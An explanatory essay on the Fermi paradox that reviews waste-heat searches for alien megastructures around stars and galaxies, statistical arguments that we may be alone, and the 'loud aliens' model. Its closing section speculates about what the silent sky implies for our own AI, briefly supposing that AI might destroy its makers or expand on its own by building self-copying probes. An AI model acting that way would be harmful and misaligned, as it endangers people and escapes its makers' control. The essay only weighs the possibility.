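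The limits on computing are also the same everywhere, but they don't limit how much computing a civilization wants. The argument for compression therefore works only if civilizations share a goal or face a danger that makes expansion unattractive whatever their goals are.

One early civilization could also impose restraint on the rest. Suppose each civilization has a 1% chance of expanding visibly, a 1% chance of policing the galaxy to stop others from expanding, and a 98% chance of doing neither. Whichever kind of active civilization appears first decides the outcome, so the chance of silence is about 50%. This assumes that the police can cover the galaxy before an expander appears. Covering it would take about a million years at a tenth of the speed of light, and the police would need probes throughout the galaxy even if they used few resources.

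Policing becomes a weaker explanation for the empty sky as astronomers search more galaxies and find them quiet. If police and expanders are equally likely to come first in each galaxy, the chance that ten galaxies are all quiet is about one in a thousand.

### Warm machines around stars

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), the largest search for waste heat around stars, combined data from three surveys of about five million stars. It looked for stars with excess mid-infrared light and excluded those that showed signs of youth, since young stars often have warm dust around them. Seven small red stars remained. To explain the extra light, a swarm would have to turn roughly 7–17% of each star's output into heat.

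Other astronomers soon found signs that some of the infrared light may come from distant galaxies. WISE, the satellite that supplied the infrared data, blurs together objects a few arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy behind a star can look like part of it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reports radio sources within about 5 arcseconds of three of the seven stars. Small red stars rarely produce steady radio emission that we can detect, while galaxies with active black holes often do.

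*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) later checked nine candidates and found significant contamination in two and weaker signs of it in three. The other four (D, E, F and I) showed no obvious signs.

The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper images than WISE, then observed D and E. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star provides only about 2% of the light from D and about 10% of the light from E. At the stars' distance from Earth, a swarm would be less than about 0.01 arcseconds wide, so it and its star would have looked like a single point.

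The project's third paper, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), now treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven stars and three more candidates. Some of them still lack direct evidence of a background galaxy, but D and E had also shown no sign of contamination in archival data.

A large search will turn up such coincidences. If one star in a million happens to lie in front of a suitable galaxy, a search of five million stars will find about five false candidates.

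If the search could have recognized any swarm around any of its stars, finding none would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one star in 1.7 million has one. The real limit is much weaker because dust can produce the same infrared excess, which forces astronomers to discard many stars that might have swarms, and because a swarm that takes only a little starlight would go unnoticed. Garrett adds that such searches detect only machines at roughly 100–600 K.

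### Whole galaxies

Other galaxies provide a better test of large-scale expansion. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) note in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that settlers travelling at 0.1–1% of the speed of light could spread across a galaxy in 100 million years or less. Astronomers should therefore find nearly every galaxy either unsettled or fully settled.

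An earlier search in the same series, known as Ĝ, covered about 100,000 galaxies. It could set limits only on swarms that took at least 50–80% of a galaxy's starlight, because dust and active black holes also glow in the infrared. Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies but modelled each one in detail. They used each galaxy's brightness in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, to estimate how much heat its stars, dust and black hole should produce. Then they tested whether adding a swarm to the model, which would dim the starlight and increase the infrared light, explained the data better.

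To measure the method's sensitivity, researchers added artificial swarms at 300 K to the data. In elliptical galaxies, most of which contain little dust, the method detected half of the swarms that absorbed 4–5% of the starlight. In dustier spiral galaxies, like the Milky Way, a swarm had to absorb about 20% to be detected half the time. None of the 129 real galaxies showed evidence of a swarm.

The method detected 112 of the 129 artificial swarms that took 25% of the starlight. If a fraction f of all galaxies had such swarms, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − f)^112, which falls to 5% when f is 2.6%. Curtis and colleagues therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have such swarms. For swarms that take 5% of the starlight, the limit is weaker, at 14.6%.

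Some galaxies remain ambiguous. When the team included a swarm in its model of the galaxy M77, the best estimate was that it absorbed 18% of the starlight and ran at about 480 K. But M77 has an active black hole whose surrounding dust gives off similar light, and the team couldn't tell from the data which explanation was better. When the team left out the galaxy's centre, the apparent swarm shrank by about half, as expected if the black hole was responsible.

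Even a civilization that controlled most of a galaxy's stars might escape this search. Stars brighter than the Sun produce about 97% of the starlight in our neighbourhood, according to *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*. If other galaxies are similar, a civilization that enclosed every dimmer star would block only about 3% of its galaxy's starlight. Curtis and colleagues note that dim stars are also the natural choice for a civilization that wants long-lasting energy.

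*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* describes a separate search for the galaxy-sized "blackbox", whose tiny computers at about 3 K would screen a whole galaxy from view and glow brightly in microwaves. The search found no such galaxy in the Planck satellite's catalogue. Nine sources passed an initial test at two frequencies, but eight matched known objects: four galaxies, a star cluster, two gas clouds and a dusty star. The ninth was too faint at a frequency between those two, where a screened galaxy would have been brighter.

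Planck could have detected a screened Milky Way up to about 2.3 billion light-years away, a range that included about 3 million galaxies. This strongly constrains complete screens but places no limit on partial ones.

Together, the galaxy searches show that civilizations rarely, if ever, capture most of a galaxy's light. Both advocates of compression and people who think civilizations are rare would expect this.

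### Cold machines would be large, not faint

Garrett argues that cold machines would be easier to notice than people assume, because a colder machine needs a larger radiator and emits the same total waste heat at longer wavelengths. At a wavelength of 0.87 millimetres, a halo of panels at 10 K would be 14 times as bright as one at 30 K radiating the same total power.

Stars are dim at these wavelengths, which helps the halo stand out. If a 12 K halo used one hundred-thousandth of the light of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, it would be about 50 times as bright as the star at 0.85 millimetres.

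Three surveys, DEBRIS, DUNES and SONS, have already looked for cold dust around hundreds of nearby stars. Garrett calculates that their data could reveal haloes releasing around 10^20 watts, about five million times humanity's present power use. Archives from the Planck satellite, the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope in Hawaii and the ALMA array in Chile could extend the search. A complete 10 K shell with the Sun's output would be bright enough for Planck's catalogue out to about 8,000 light-years, so the catalogue could already contain one that nobody has recognized.

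Nobody has yet published the reanalysis needed to turn these archives into limits on cold machines. Garrett is preparing papers on the dust surveys and the Planck catalogue.

Natural sources would again be the main difficulty. Garrett proposes several ways to tell them apart:

- *Colour.* Dust grains radiate poorly at long wavelengths, while large panels should radiate about equally well across the range.
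- *Gas.* Natural clouds usually contain molecules that emit at particular wavelengths. A halo of machines should not.
- *Motion.* A halo moves across the sky with its star, while a distant galaxy stays fixed. This test would guard against the kind of mistake that produced the Hephaistos candidates.

A halo could still be too faint to see if it used little power. Cold machines can hide a civilization only if it accepts the limited computing that a modest power supply allows, or uses reversible computing to do much more with the same power.

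### What each view predicts

| Machine or strategy | Expected sign | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hot swarms | Mid-infrared glow | Partly tested: no confirmed case among five million stars or in 129 galaxies |
| Screened galaxies near the CMB temperature | Microwave glow | Tested in about 3 million galaxies, with none found |
| Cold haloes around stars | Far-infrared and submillimetre glow | Not yet tested, though suitable archives exist |
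| Small dark bodies between stars | Almost no heat | Not tested, and probably too faint |
| Black-hole computers | High-energy neutrinos and light | Barely tested |
| Sleeping civilizations | Signs of guarding or gathering resources | Barely tested |
| Quiet probes | Small artefacts in the solar system or near other stars | Barely tested |

Wright considers hot swarms the best use of scarce material. They are also the easiest to look for, but even the search for them is incomplete, because the best ones might be above the temperatures most searches cover.

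Small dark bodies would be much harder to detect. Garrett calculates that a single 12 K machine releasing 10^12 watts would produce a signal of about 10^-11 janskys from 65 light-years away. A sensitive survey can detect signals down to about 2 × 10^-3 janskys, so the machine would be 200 million times too faint. Gravity might reveal a drifting planet, but it wouldn't show whether the planet was a computer.

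Dvali and Osmanov argue that black-hole computers would produce neutrinos even if their builders were made of particles unknown to us. Astronomers would still have to distinguish those neutrinos from the ones that natural sources emit.

Civilizations waiting for a colder universe might leave nearly everything untouched until then. The clearest evidence for them would be a sign that they were protecting resources, such as the sudden end of a process that wastes a lot of energy. An ordinary galaxy full of shining stars is weak evidence either way, since such a civilization might be able to do without the lost starlight.

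*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that quiet probes do not solve the uniformity problem, even though they would let a civilization expand without leaving a visible mark on its galaxy. If even one old civilization within reach had sent out probes, some should have arrived in the solar system, so the lack of artefacts here counts against quiet expansion too. The argument is only as strong as the search for artefacts, which is far from thorough.

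An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against some forms of expansion but very weak evidence for compression. The most compact machines are the hardest to detect, so the sky would look empty whether they were common or nonexistent.

### Perhaps nobody is there

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the lack of any sign of other civilizations seems surprising partly because people multiply single best guesses for uncertain probabilities. In one of their examples, a star produces a civilization only if nine conditions hold, and each condition's probability could be anything from 0 to 20%. Using the average of 10% for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible.

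Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead drew the nine probabilities at random many times. The galaxy was empty in about 21% of cases, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny. The average number of civilizations can therefore be high even when there is a substantial chance that there are none.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 53–99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39–85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These estimates use ranges that reflect current scientific uncertainty, and they take into account the absence of any detected alien civilizations. They depend heavily on how hard it is for life to begin, which nobody knows.

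This explanation competes directly with compression, and the silence can't decide between them. Suppose someone starts with three possibilities:

- We are alone (30%).
- There are 1,000 other civilizations, and a shared cause keeps them all invisible (10%).
- There are 1,000 other civilizations, and each has an independent 1% chance of expanding visibly (60%).

Seeing nothing nearly rules out the independent civilizations. The chance that we are alone rises to 75% and the chance of a shared cause rises to 25%, but the first is still three times as likely as the second, because we would expect to see nothing in either case.

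Finding that life had started independently on Mars, for example, would suggest that the origin of life is not the step that makes civilizations rare. Other civilizations would then be more likely to exist, and so it would be more likely that something keeps us from seeing them. The explanation might be compression, but it could equally be that civilizations tend to destroy themselves.

### Expanders that have not reached us

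A different explanation is that some civilizations do expand, but they are rare and their light hasn't reached us. Robin Hanson and three colleagues developed this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilization "loud" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents new civilizations from arising there.

If a civilization can arise only after several very unlikely steps in evolution, long-lived planets have far more chances to produce one. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear much later than ours. To explain why ours appeared so early, Hanson and colleagues propose that loud civilizations eventually fill the universe. Nothing like humanity can arise after that, so every civilization like ours has to appear early.

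Evidence from the empty sky is subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in some circumstances. We couldn't have evolved here if a loud civilization had already taken over, so we would find our region unoccupied even if loud civilizations were fairly common elsewhere.

Whether we would see an expanding civilization in the distance depends on its speed. Suppose it starts expanding a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light takes a billion years to reach us. At half the speed of light, its probes take two billion years, so we would have a billion years to see them coming. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about ten million years.

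The table also compares volumes. If loud civilizations all started at a given time, the ones we could see by now lie within a sphere whose radius is the distance light has travelled since then. The ones that would have reached us lie within a smaller sphere. The last column gives the number of civilizations between the two spheres for each one inside the smaller sphere.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Warning from a billion light-years away | Visible but not yet here, for each that would have arrived |
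|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 999 |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 7 |
| 99% | 10 million years | 0.03 |

If expanders were slow, most civilizations like ours would see them long before they arrived, so our empty sky would be good evidence that few exist. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, most observers see nothing until shortly before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues use this reasoning to infer that expanders are fast. They estimate that expanders already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

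Compression could still be common in this model. We should expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole history of our galaxy only if no more than about one quiet civilization in 10,000 turns loud. In the model, nearly every civilization can stay home, but not all of them have to, which avoids the uniformity problem.

The timing puzzle may have another answer. Corbet notes that small red stars produce intense flares and that their planets may always keep the same side facing the star. If civilizations can't arise on these planets, far fewer will appear in the distant future, and humanity looks less early. The argument also treats humanity as typical of all the civilizations that will ever arise, which is disputed.

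### What silence suggests about our own AI

Nobody knows whether any earlier civilization built advanced AI. If 1,000 had, and none had expanded, it would be reasonable to expect the same of ours. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating an unknown chance from past cases, would put the chance that our AI will expand at one in 1,002.

Suppose we start with even odds that there were 1,000 other civilizations or none. Suppose we also know nothing about how often civilizations expand, so their shared chance of expanding is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. We would give our own AI a 50% chance of expanding before looking at the sky, and a 49.95% chance after seeing no one. We would conclude that we were almost certainly alone, so we would learn almost nothing about what AIs do.

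The result is different if we also assume an even chance that some shared cause stops every civilization from expanding. The estimated chance that our AI will expand then starts at 25% and falls to about 17% when we see an empty sky. The empty sky now matters more, but how much it matters depends on the probability we gave the shared cause before looking.

Universal restraint could also have causes other than a preference for compact computers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions a proposal by Garrett that rapid progress in AI may stop civilizations before they can establish themselves on several planets. This might happen because AI destroys them. But an AI that outlived its makers could expand, so their destruction would explain the silence only if the AI also failed or chose not to expand.

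An empty sky is equally poor evidence that our AI will expand. It suggests that much matter is unclaimed, but an AI might not want that matter. It doesn't rule out rivals either, because fast expanders could be approaching unseen. And if only one civilization in 10,000 turns loud, we can infer little from that rate about a particular AI whose makers can examine its goals and decide whether to let it build self-copying probes.
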